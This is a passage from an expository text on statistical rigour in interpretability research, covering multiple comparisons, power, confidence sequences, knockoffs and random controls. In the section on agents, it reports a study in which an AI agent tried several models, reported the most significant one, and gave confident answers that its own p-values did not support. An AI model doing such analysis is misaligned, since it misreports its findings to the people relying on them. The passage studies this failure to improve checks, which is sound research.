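The reversals remove any real tendency to help or harm. Each reversal applies to all the variants at once, so variants that changed the same answers still do so in the shuffled data. If the best variant gained 20 correct answers in the real data, and the largest gain in the shuffled data was at least 20 in 3,000 of 10,000 repetitions, the corrected p-value is 0.30. The method is approximate when all the variants share one baseline, but it works well with many questions.

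The correction shrinks as the overlap grows. For 20 variants whose gains have a correlation of 0.9, a two-sided version of the test requires a gain of about 2.5 standard errors, compared with 3.0 for Bonferroni and 2.0 for a single test.

### The three-sigma rule for attention heads

Many comparisons can also affect the search for patterns. Li and colleagues kept a pattern if at least one of BERT's 144 heads scored more than three standard deviations above the average head. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, each head would pass with a probability of 0.00135. On average, 0.19 heads would pass for each pattern, and the probability that at least one passed would be

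1 − (1 − 0.00135)^144 = 18%.

With ten candidate patterns, none of them real, at least one would pass 86% of the time.

These figures are only a rough guide, because real scores don't follow a bell curve. The score is a share of attention, so it can't be negative, and a few heads may score far above the rest. In an exponential distribution, which has this shape, 1.8% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so two or three of the 144 heads would pass for each pattern. The heads also process the same texts and build on each other's output, so their scores aren't independent.

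The rule can also miss heads that do follow a pattern. If 15 or more heads followed the pattern equally strongly and all the others followed it equally weakly, the strong heads would raise the standard deviation so much that none of them could pass.

A permutation test doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. For the matching-token pattern, researchers could keep each head's attention weights but shuffle the words among the positions in each text. They would then calculate how far each head's score exceeds its average over the shuffles. For every shuffle, they would record the largest excess among the 144 heads. A head would pass if its excess on the real text was larger than 95% of these maxima. The test would also exclude a head in which every word attends only to itself, because its score would be the same on the real text as in every shuffle, making its excess zero.

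Both rules test only whether a pattern is present. The neighbour patterns passed the three-sigma rule but lowered the summariser's score when used alone.

### Three sources of noise

A measured gain varies with the choice of test questions, the training seed and, for models that sample their answers at random, the answers they happen to give. If researchers use n questions, train each version s times and sample k answers per question from each trained model, then roughly

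variance of the gain = Q/n + T/s + A/(n·s·k).

Q is the variance of the gain between questions, T the variance between training runs, and A the variance from sampling answers. Adding questions reduces the Q and A terms but leaves T/s unchanged.

Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer, so A is zero. The choice of 1,000 questions contributes a standard error of 1 point, and so does training each version only once.

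| Questions | Training runs per version | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 points |

Researchers who can do only one training run per version gain little from a bigger test. They can ignore T if they claim only that a mask improves one particular trained model.

Sampling several answers per question matters most on small tests, such as the mathematics tests on which Hochlehnert and colleagues found large variation in 2025. Suppose a test's 30 questions are drawn at random from a large pool, and a model has an 80% chance of solving each question in half the pool and a 20% chance for the rest. The standard error of its accuracy is 9.1 percentage points with one answer per question and 5.8 with sixteen. More answers can't reduce it below 5.5, because another 30 questions might be easier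 or harder. Much of this remaining error cancels out if researchers compare two models on the same questions.

Noise can also affect which features researchers choose to study. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores researchers use to rank SAE features by how easy they are to interpret. One language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, and a second scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

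The researchers measured how much of the variation in these scores came from lasting differences between features. For the oldest of four scoring methods, the share was 86% to 93% when they reworded the descriptions, but about zero when they drew a different random sample of texts from the same collection. For three of the four methods, the top ten features from two samples overlapped about as much as random lists would. Average scores were much more stable and did not reveal the problem. A researcher who picks ten "highly interpretable" features from one sample may therefore be picking them largely at random.

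### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects a real gain of a given size. If a mask changes 10% of the answers on 1,000 questions, the measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. A true gain of 1 point will be significant only about 17% of the time. To be significant, the measured gain must be at least 1.96 points, almost twice the true value. A study with low power therefore usually misses a small gain, and overestimates it when it finds one.

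For 80% power in a single two-sided test, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. If c is the share of answers whose correctness changes and g is the gain, the number of questions needed is

n = c·(2.8/g)².

For c = 0.10 and g = 0.01, n is about 7,800 questions. A Bonferroni correction for 20 variants raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.9 and n to roughly 15,000. Correcting for 1,600 variants raises n to about 25,000, so 80 times as many variants require less than twice as many questions. The size of the gain has a larger effect, because halving g quadruples n.

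On a 30-question test where a change affects 20% of the answers, the gain must be about 23 points, or seven questions, to be detected with 80% power. The best steering result on AIME was four extra correct answers, well below that threshold.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often check a running experiment and stop when the result becomes significant. Each check is another comparison, even if the experiment tests only one variant. Five evenly spaced checks raise the probability of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

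*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to interpretability experiments. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a probability of at least 95% that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check the results and stop at any point without losing this guarantee.

A simple version divides the allowed 5% error among all possible sample sizes. It uses 3.0% for the first observation, 0.8% for the second, and so on in proportion to 1/n². For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n observations extends

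√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

either side of the average, where δₙ is the error allowed at that point. After 1,000 observations this is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a similar interval that allows only one check.

A narrower version imagines a gambler who starts with $1 for each possible value m of the true average and bets that the scores will differ from m. If the bet is λ and the next score is B, her money is multiplied by 1 + λ(B − m). If m is correct, the bets are fair and the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so the interval excludes every m against which she has reached $20. For example, if m is 0.5, λ is 0.5 and every score is 0.9, each score multiplies her money by 1.2, and 17 scores are enough to exclude 0.5. She reaches $20 against wrong values quickly when the scores vary little.

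Asiaee tested both versions on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Asiaee corrupted the prompt, restored the activations of selected attention heads, and measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" returned. A set of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and a set of three recovered 96.4%. The simple version needed 1,875 tests to establish that the 13 heads recovered at least 90%, while the gambling version needed 102.

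The gambling interval can also change a conclusion. In a comparison of two ways of simplifying a digit classifier, the paired difference was 3.3 points. The simple interval of ±6.7 points around that difference includes zero, but the gambling interval of ±1.6 points doesn't.

Both versions allow researchers to choose when to stop, but they don't correct for selecting which results to report. If researchers report the best of K components, Asiaee suggests dividing the allowed error by K. The result also depends on how researchers disturb the model. One simplified digit classifier agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when the test swapped a tenth of its internal values, but 68.9% when it swapped half, so an interval calculated for the mild test doesn't apply to the severe one.

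### False discoveries among SAE features

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so many of them will correlate with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate with a method introduced in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014).

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A program generated an artificial copy of every feature, called a knockoff. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the program generates it without using the labels. A regression then predicted the labels from all 1,024 variables, and each feature received the score

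W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t)/(number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Here t was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features can have scored below −0.158.

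The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so any one list may contain a higher share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 are false is therefore too strong. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that behave like the real features. The program drew them from a bell curve, which is a poor match for a feature that is rarely active, and one of the selected features was active on only about 5% of the inputs.

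The paper also treats the remaining 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't show that they are. The test measures what each feature adds to all the others, so two features that track the same aspect of a review could both fail. With only one small model and one random seed, it is unclear how much the list would change if the experiment were repeated.

Even a correct list of features shows only which ones are associated with the label. In the "Turkish" example from Guo and colleagues, the top-ranked feature had almost no effect, although they had selected the candidates with the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

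### Using features to suggest hypotheses

Researchers can also use SAEs to generate hypotheses to test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects features that predict the outcome, and uses a language model to describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" becomes a hypothesis about what attracts clicks.

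Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods have often been better at detecting it or steering a model towards it. But searching for unknown concepts involves many comparisons. One SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress had a feature for people named Katie or Kathryn. If that feature happened to predict a speaker's party, the reason might be a few speeches about one person.

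Researchers can check such a hypothesis on speeches that were not used to train the SAE or choose the feature. They label each new speech using only the written description, then test whether the labels predict the party. This tests the hypothesis as a reader would understand it, which may differ from what activates the feature. If they check 20 descriptions, they need to correct for 20 tests, however many features the SAE has. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly recommends generating hypotheses on a large scale and then testing them with formal methods designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

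Movva and colleagues report about twice as many significant findings on real datasets as earlier methods. But a hypothesis can be significant because it is a proxy for another variable. For example, headlines about surprise might be more common on a popular topic. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the selection step so that researchers can account for such variables.

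### Agents that trust the most significant model

AI agents can now carry out a whole statistical analysis, including the choice of tests. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 11 datasets with a yes/no question about each. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

The researchers ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on a copy with each column shuffled separately, which destroys all relationships in the data. They also made small changes that shouldn't affect a careful analyst, such as renaming the columns or adding a sentence expressing a strong belief in one answer.

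A single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets, but a "yes" was well supported in only five. In five others, the average answer on the real data was "no". In the last, about class sizes and school results, the average was a weak "yes" of 55.8, but the answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to support it.

The agent sometimes gave a confident "yes" on shuffled data. In most of these cases, it either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several models and relied on the most significant result. In one such misunderstanding, it reported p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 for a link between having children and having fewer affairs, but still answered 80.

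In another shuffled dataset, the question was whether children's tendency to copy others varied with age and culture. The agent fitted two models to data from eight places. Neither model showed an effect of age, and one showed no differences between places. In the other, the smallest p-value for a place was about 0.006, and the agent answered 70. Each model tested seven differences between places and one age effect, for a total of 16 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would raise 0.006 to about 0.10.

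A second agent that reviewed the analyses could not reliably identify the unstable ones. Its predictions of how often a repeat analysis would give a higher answer correlated only weakly with the actual frequency (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data). Human analysts also disagreed on one of the datasets, about red cards in football, where 76% of their 29 analyses reached a "yes", compared with 86% of the main agent's. The study covers only one main agent, so its error rates may not apply to newer agents.

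Agents that search for useful patterns inside models could make the same mistakes. Running the whole search on data with no real relationship, as Rewolinski and colleagues did, shows how often it finds a pattern anyway. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend the same kind of check and stress that it must include the rule for choosing which result to report. Researchers then don't have to count the comparisons, because the search makes as many on the shuffled data as it usually does. An agent's code and logs can also record failed attempts that a person might forget to write down.

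### What a correction cannot do

A correction can't account for tests that nobody recorded. If researchers tried 200 settings but recorded only 20, the Bonferroni p-value threshold will be 0.0025 when it should be 0.00025.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also cannot explain why a gain occurred. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers that used causal language. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal claim, and the papers repeatedly relied on good validation scores instead. Two people who checked 30 papers found the same general pattern, although the exact counts depended on how they classified the papers. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating an effect accurately from showing that an explanation has the right causal structure.

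In the work on visual question answering, the gain from human cues was large enough to remain significant after correcting for thousands of comparisons. But random cues produced the same gain, so its significance did not show that it came from the content of the human cues.

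## Random patterns, equal capacity and simple baselines as controls

Researchers can test whether a pattern's content matters by replacing it with a meaningless one, called a matched random control, and keeping everything else the same. If a mask raises accuracy by 2.0 points and random masks of the same kind raise it by 1.5 points on average, only about 0.5 points come from the content. More test questions would not reveal this, because they would only make the estimate of the 2.0-point gain more precise.

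### Choosing the control

The right control depends on how researchers changed the model.

| Change | Control | What the control keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Random mask that forbids equally many pairs | Sparsity, layers and heads |
| Steering | Random direction of equal length | Strength, layer and token positions |
| Switching off heads | Equally many random heads from the same layers | Amount and depth of the damage |
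| Training with human labels | The same labels, shuffled between examples | Number and typical position of the marks |

A mask that limits attention to the same sentence also limits it to nearby words, while a random mask scatters it over the whole text. If the sentence mask gives higher accuracy, the reason may be that the words are close together rather than that they share a sentence. A stricter control divides the text into pieces with the same lengths as the real sentences but in a different order, so the boundaries fall in the wrong places. For sentences of 5, 20 and 10 words, the pieces could be 20, 10 and 5 words long.

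A control for the matching-token rule could link arbitrary words, such as "buy" and "visitors", instead of repeated ones, such as the two copies of "photos". The arbitrary links should stay the same every time the model processes that text, because the real links do.

A random direction is a fairly weak control for steering. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so a random direction will mostly have little overlap with the directions the model uses. Steering with an unrelated SAE feature is a harder test, because the later layers probably use that feature's direction.

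Random controls must also get the same search for a good setting as the interpretable features. If researchers screened 46 features and reported the best, each random result should be the best of 46 random directions, chosen on the same selection data. Otherwise, the reported feature may beat the random ones only because it was picked from more candidates.

### How many random draws

A single random pattern may happen to be unusually good or bad, so researchers need several. If content makes no difference, the real pattern is just one more draw and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This gives the p-value

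p = (1 + number of random results at least as good)/(1 + number of draws).

Suppose researchers test a mask against 99 random ones.

| Random masks at least as good | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| 12 | 13/100 = 0.13 |

The added 1 counts the real mask. Without it, a real mask that beat every random one would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

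A p-value of 0.05 or lower requires at least 19 random draws. A Bonferroni correction for 20 variants lowers the threshold to 0.0025 and raises the minimum to 399 draws. More draws also make the p-value more precise. If the p-value would be 0.05 with unlimited draws, the estimate from 99 draws typically varies by about 0.02, and the estimate from 999 by about 0.007.

Running many random draws is practical for steering or switching off heads, but not if each draw means training a new model. With five draws, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. Five draws are still much better than none. Li and colleagues' rules raised ROUGE-1 by 0.92. If five random masks had each changed it by less than 0.1, that would be strong evidence that the content of the rules mattered, despite a p-value of 0.17.

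### Random attention matrices

Li and colleagues had reason to worry about random masks because *Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) had replaced a transformer's attention weights with grids of numbers that started out random and were the same for every text. The numbers changed during training in one version and stayed fixed in another.

| Attention | English to German (BLEU) | Language modelling (perplexity) |
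|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.67 | 38.21 |
| Random at first, then trained | 27.27 | 40.60 |
| Random throughout | 23.89 | 50.52 |

The well-known result that random attention nearly matches learned attention comes from the middle row, where the grids were random only at the start of training. When Tay and colleagues inspected the grids in the language model, they found that many had learned to give more weight to nearby words. A control that is trained may therefore learn the pattern it is supposed to lack. The grids in the last row stayed random and did clearly worse, although 23.89 is still surprisingly good.

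Even the trained grids scored well below ordinary attention on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests (61.1 against 70.3). Many of these tests involve judging how two passages are related, and a fixed grid can't link matching words whose positions vary. On a test of sentiment in single sentences, the gap was only 1 point.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested the random version and found the same contrast. In translation it scored 26.44 and the ordinary model scored 26.62, but on SuperGLUE it scored 54.27 and the ordinary model scored 71.66.

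In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) separately tested two changes that the earlier work had combined. In one model, they made the attention grid random and fixed. In another, they froze only the parameters that compute attention, so the attention weights still depended on the text. They tuned the training settings for each version.

| Model | Sentiment of reviews | Retrieval |
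|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6% | 100% |
| Frozen attention parameters | 90.9% | 97.0% |
| Fixed random grid | 92.6% | 11.2% |

In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one of them. The fixed grid performs very poorly at this, but it does slightly better than ordinary attention at judging reviews. A random control is therefore informative only on a task where the pattern could matter. If researchers tested a rule about repeated names only on reviews, a tie with random masks would be weak evidence about whether the rule helps retrieval.

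### Trees without grammar

Before transformers, some language models combined the words of a sentence in the order given by its grammatical structure, or parse tree. These models often did better than ones that read from left to right, so grammar seemed to help.

In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) replaced the parse trees with trivial ones. A balanced tree repeatedly splits the sentence in half, whatever the words are. A right-branching tree combines the last two words first, then adds the others one at a time, moving towards the start. The table gives scores for four of their ten tasks, averaged over five runs. The first two columns are accuracies and the last two are BLEU scores.

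| Structure | Relation between two nouns | Inference | Translation | Reproducing the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | 67.4 | 82.8 | 21.3 | 67.0 |
| Parse tree | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Balanced tree | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Right-branching tree | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |

The right-branching tree, which contains no grammar, improves translation by 1.8 points. The 0.9-point gain in the first two rows is therefore not enough to show that grammar improves translation.

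Shi and colleagues suggest that the shape of the tree is responsible. A right-branching tree puts the first words closest to the final summary of the sentence, which helps a model that produces its output from the first word onwards. In a balanced tree, all words are about equally close to the summary. For a 32-word sentence, each word is five steps from the top of a balanced tree, but up to 31 steps from the top of a tree that adds one word at a time.

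A left-branching tree has as many parameters as the balanced tree but did worse on most of the tasks, so extra parameters can't fully explain the balanced tree's performance.

Each of these trees has a shape with its own advantages, so they are not random draws. Their results show that the gains did not require grammar, but not that any tree would produce them. Random trees with the same depths as the parse trees would have tested the role of grammar more directly.

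*A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) also describes balanced trees built without grammar, with two different trees for each training sentence. Comparing them with a single parse tree per sentence would be unequal, because the model trained on balanced trees would get twice as many training examples. The question matters much less in practice now because transformers don't need a tree.

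### Features against random directions

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses a more carefully matched random control. The researchers steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, against three SAE features at once. The features seemed to represent philosophy of mind, statements such as "I am an AI", and wonder at the universe. Suppressing any one of them at this strength left ordinary tasks intact. Suppressing all three left some answers with the right form but no meaningful content. A recipe for tomato soup, for example, listed "Tomato Vc. 100+" as an ingredient.

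Perhaps any change of that size would have had the same effect. A single random direction of length 1 needs a higher strength to match it, because the original change added three such directions together. Their sum had length 1.91, compared with √3, or about 1.7, if they had been exactly perpendicular. At a strength of 500, the total change was therefore about 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with random directions at a strength of 1,000 and checked that both changes altered the length and angle of the activations by nearly the same amount.

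| Steering | Answers with meaningless placeholders |
|---|---|
| The three features | 7 of 72 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

Answers produced with the same direction aren't independent, so the fairest comparison is between directions. Each random direction produced 48 answers, so it would need five placeholder answers to match the three features' rate of 9.7%. The random directions produced six placeholder answers in total, so at most one of them can have reached that rate. The p-value is therefore 1/51 (0.02) or 2/51 (0.04). The other sets of features are a stricter control, but there are only five of them, and the p-value is 0.17.

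The random directions reduced the variety of words in the answers by about a third, so comparing the features only with the unsteered model would have wrongly attributed to them damage that any large change causes. The other sets of features also did a different kind of harm, with between 8% and 54% of their answers too short or repeating the same word or character many times, compared with 4% for the original three. The finding is that these features cause one particular kind of damage, and it depends on a detector designed to find that kind.

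The experiment measures damage and doesn't test whether steering can improve accuracy. The same control would suit the reasoning features of Galichin and colleagues, who report steering gains without such a control.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

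*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. Its examples include probes, SAEs and methods that look for circuits, all of which can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. Such a network has learned nothing, so there is no learned mechanism to explain. The paper therefore proposes randomised networks as the standard of comparison:

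1. Apply the method to the trained network and measure how well the explanation fits, for example by a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network and repeat the whole procedure, including the training of the probe.
3. Do this many times, then calculate the p-value with the formula for random draws.

One experiment used probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that the vector for "wonderful" goes with positive reviews. In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

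The third experiment tested the claim that language models contain a map of the world, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. By the end of the network, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, but much of the location information was already in the word vectors.

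Each way of randomising preserves something different, and so tests a different claim.

| What researchers randomise | What remains | What a better result for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | The architecture and the input texts | Training produced the effect |
| The layers, but not the word vectors | What the model learned about single words | The trained layers add something |
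| One block | Everything learned elsewhere | That block contributes |
| The orientation of the activations | Lengths and angles | Particular neurons or directions matter |
| The labels | The trained network | The link with the labels isn't chance |

Rotating all the activations is a sensible control for a claim about a single neuron, but it is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe. The probe's weights can be rotated to match, so its accuracy stays exactly the same.

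Researchers can also randomise the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions that keep random starting values in either the half that computes the features' activations or the half that holds their directions. These versions scored only 3% to 8% below the trained SAEs when predicting a label from five features, so good predictions are weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

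All these tests evaluate explanations, not gains in accuracy. A network with random parameters can't answer questions, so it has no useful accuracy for a pattern to improve. To test a gain, researchers should keep the trained network and randomise the pattern. The two tests can give different results. For example, probes might find repeated words as easily in a random network as in a trained one, yet a rule that links repeated words could still improve a summariser.

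### Equal size, computation and tuning

A model with random patterns usually has as many parameters as the model with the real patterns, but the original model may have fewer. If a change adds parameters, a fair comparison needs to add the same number to the original model, as Li and colleagues did when they tested new heads without patterns.

Tay and colleagues included such a control when they added their trained grids to ordinary attention. The combined model scored 84.1 on GLUE, another collection of language tests, compared with 83.5 for the ordinary model and 82.8 for an enlarged one. They say the enlarged model has about 10 million extra parameters, but elsewhere they list 292 million parameters for the combined model and 223 million for the ordinary one, so the enlarged model may not match the combined model in size.

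Computation should match too, which for a steered reasoning model means comparing answers of equal length.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. One approach is to train every version with the same settings. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, testing 19 published changes to the transformer in models with 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and almost exactly the same amount of computation. Six changes significantly raised the average score on 12 benchmarks, but only two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. A gate like the one Qiu and colleagues tested, combined with another change, gained 0.3 points, which is within the noise.

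The best result came from Softpick, a replacement for softmax, which gained 0.9 points, about four times the standard deviation between seeds. But Zhao and colleagues estimated that standard deviation from only three training runs. A test that accounts for the small number of runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, above the corrected significance threshold of 0.0026, so even this result is not statistically significant.

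Identical settings also favour the original design if they suit it best. A new design that needs a lower learning rate, for example, would look worse than it is. The alternative is to search equally for the best settings for each version, as Dong and colleagues did. This takes more compute, but no version gains an advantage from getting more attempts.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and side effects

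A pattern can beat every random control and still not be worth using. Suppose steering with a "reflection" feature raises accuracy from 70% to 73%, while steering with random directions leaves it at 70%. If instructing the model to check each answer raises accuracy to 74%, the instruction is the better choice.

Orgad and colleagues criticise the habit of comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". The best of several steering methods may still be worse than a sentence added to the prompt. In AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to measure what a method adds beyond such simple alternatives, using ordinary metrics such as accuracy.

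This comparison should also put as much effort into the baselines as into the feature. A feature chosen from thousands should not be compared with the first prompt someone tried. Fine-tuning should use the same labelled examples that researchers used to find the feature, because otherwise the comparison partly measures the effect of having more data.

Orgad and colleagues also ask whether a change affects unrelated abilities. If a feature really controls the tone of a review, changing it should not alter the facts in the review or lower the model's scores on other tests. Lee and colleagues warn that changing a feature often affects several behaviours and can have different effects on similar inputs. They describe a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

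Crude measures easily miss side effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common checks for broken text missed some answers whose vocabulary had shrunk to about a third of its normal variety. Zhao and colleagues found that a design that replaced softmax with a sigmoid function had only 2.4% higher prediction error on ordinary text than the original, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower.

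### Must exploratory work beat a baseline?

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by its usefulness. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defended curiosity-driven research in 2025, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to practical results. A method that performs worse than prompting today may lead to findings that become valuable later, and researchers might abandon it too early if every paper had to report an improvement.

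Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable and need not be useful immediately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its proposed tests. Neither point applies to a claim that a pattern improves a model. A researcher who notices that some heads link repeated names can publish the observation without beating any baseline. She needs the random control if she also claims that strengthening the links makes the model more accurate because of what they represent. If she recommends the method to engineers, she also needs the comparison with prompting.
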